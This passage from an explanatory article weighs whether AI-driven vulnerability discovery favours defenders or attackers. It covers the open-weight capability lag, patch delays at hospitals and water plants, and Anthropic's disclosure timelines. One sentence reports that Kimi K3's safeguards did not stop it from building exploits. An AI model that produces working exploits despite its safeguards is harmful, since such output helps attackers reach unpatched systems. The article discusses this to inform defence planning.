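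If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, which AISI's results can't establish, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, performed "significantly below" the leading models. But the model came out only three months after Mythos Preview, so its result is weak evidence of whether the lag has grown. Kimi K3 was still the strongest open-weight model so far, and its safeguards didn't stop it from building exploits, according to The Decoder.

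For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same lag would end between about March and June 2027, two months later than for GPT-6 Astra.

A seven-month lead is short given how slowly repairs have gone. Project Glasswing had been running for nearly that long when Anthropic reported 629 patches. Organisations that install fixes within 60 to 90 days could still benefit from most of the lead if they received the patches early. A hospital that took healthcare's average of 491 days to install a patch would finish about nine months after the lead ended, even if it received the patch on the first day.

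### Who gains more

Defenders have some large advantages. A software maker can search its code before releasing it, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Anthropic expects these advantages to make important software much safer in the long run, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they repair them.

Attackers have less work to do, because they don't have to repair anything. Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, told the Associated Press that defenders have to replace a vulnerable component with one that someone has fixed, tested and approved. Attackers also may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its maintainers fix 95. An attacker whose model finds ten of the original 100 at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one that hasn't been fixed.

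That calculation assumes the two sides' models find unrelated flaws. If they mostly find the same ones, most of the attacker's ten will be among the 95 that the maintainers have fixed, and searching first gives defenders much more protection. There is some evidence of overlap. Two groups independently worked out that the PHP flaws were exploitable, and Anthropic's ledger lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Garrity treats the duplicates as a sign of failure, since they suggest other people are finding flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. He's right about the danger of waiting, but the same overlap means prompt repairs also remove flaws that attackers would probably have found.

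Faster discovery therefore favours defenders when they control the code and can deliver fixes quickly, as Mozilla can with Firefox. It favours attackers when a project has too few maintainers or its users run versions that no longer get fixes.

### Operators that can't patch quickly

Many infrastructure operators are in the weaker position, at least for their industrial equipment. The NCSC wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but a water company can't stop treating water each time a supplier releases a fix. Shutting down a treatment plant, unlike taking a website offline for a day, may cause the harm that the operator is trying to prevent.

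A discovery by defenders can even leave such an operator worse off for a while. Attackers may not know that the flaw exists until the fix comes out. They can then study the patch to find the flaw, while the plant controller in the example stays vulnerable until day 180.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shows how hard it is to set one timetable for everyone. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will generally publish some details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, down from 90 days. It will publish sooner if a patch comes out first. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers and gives attackers less time to find the flaw themselves. Anthropic will usually wait 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details. That is ample time to patch the office program, but the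 controller would remain unpatched for 150 days after the details came out. The policy allows a longer wait when a patch is unusually complex to install, though secrecy helps less if other people's models are finding the same flaws.

Operators that patch slowly therefore need defences that work without a patch, such as separating the plant from the office and requiring a second proof of identity at login. They can also patch the office quickly. If an attacker can reach the controller only through the office network, the controller's 178 days of exposure matter much less, because the attacker must first get in during the office program's five days of exposure. But patching the office on day 7 doesn't remove an intruder who got in on day 3. Unless someone finds that intruder, they have until day 180 to reach the controller.
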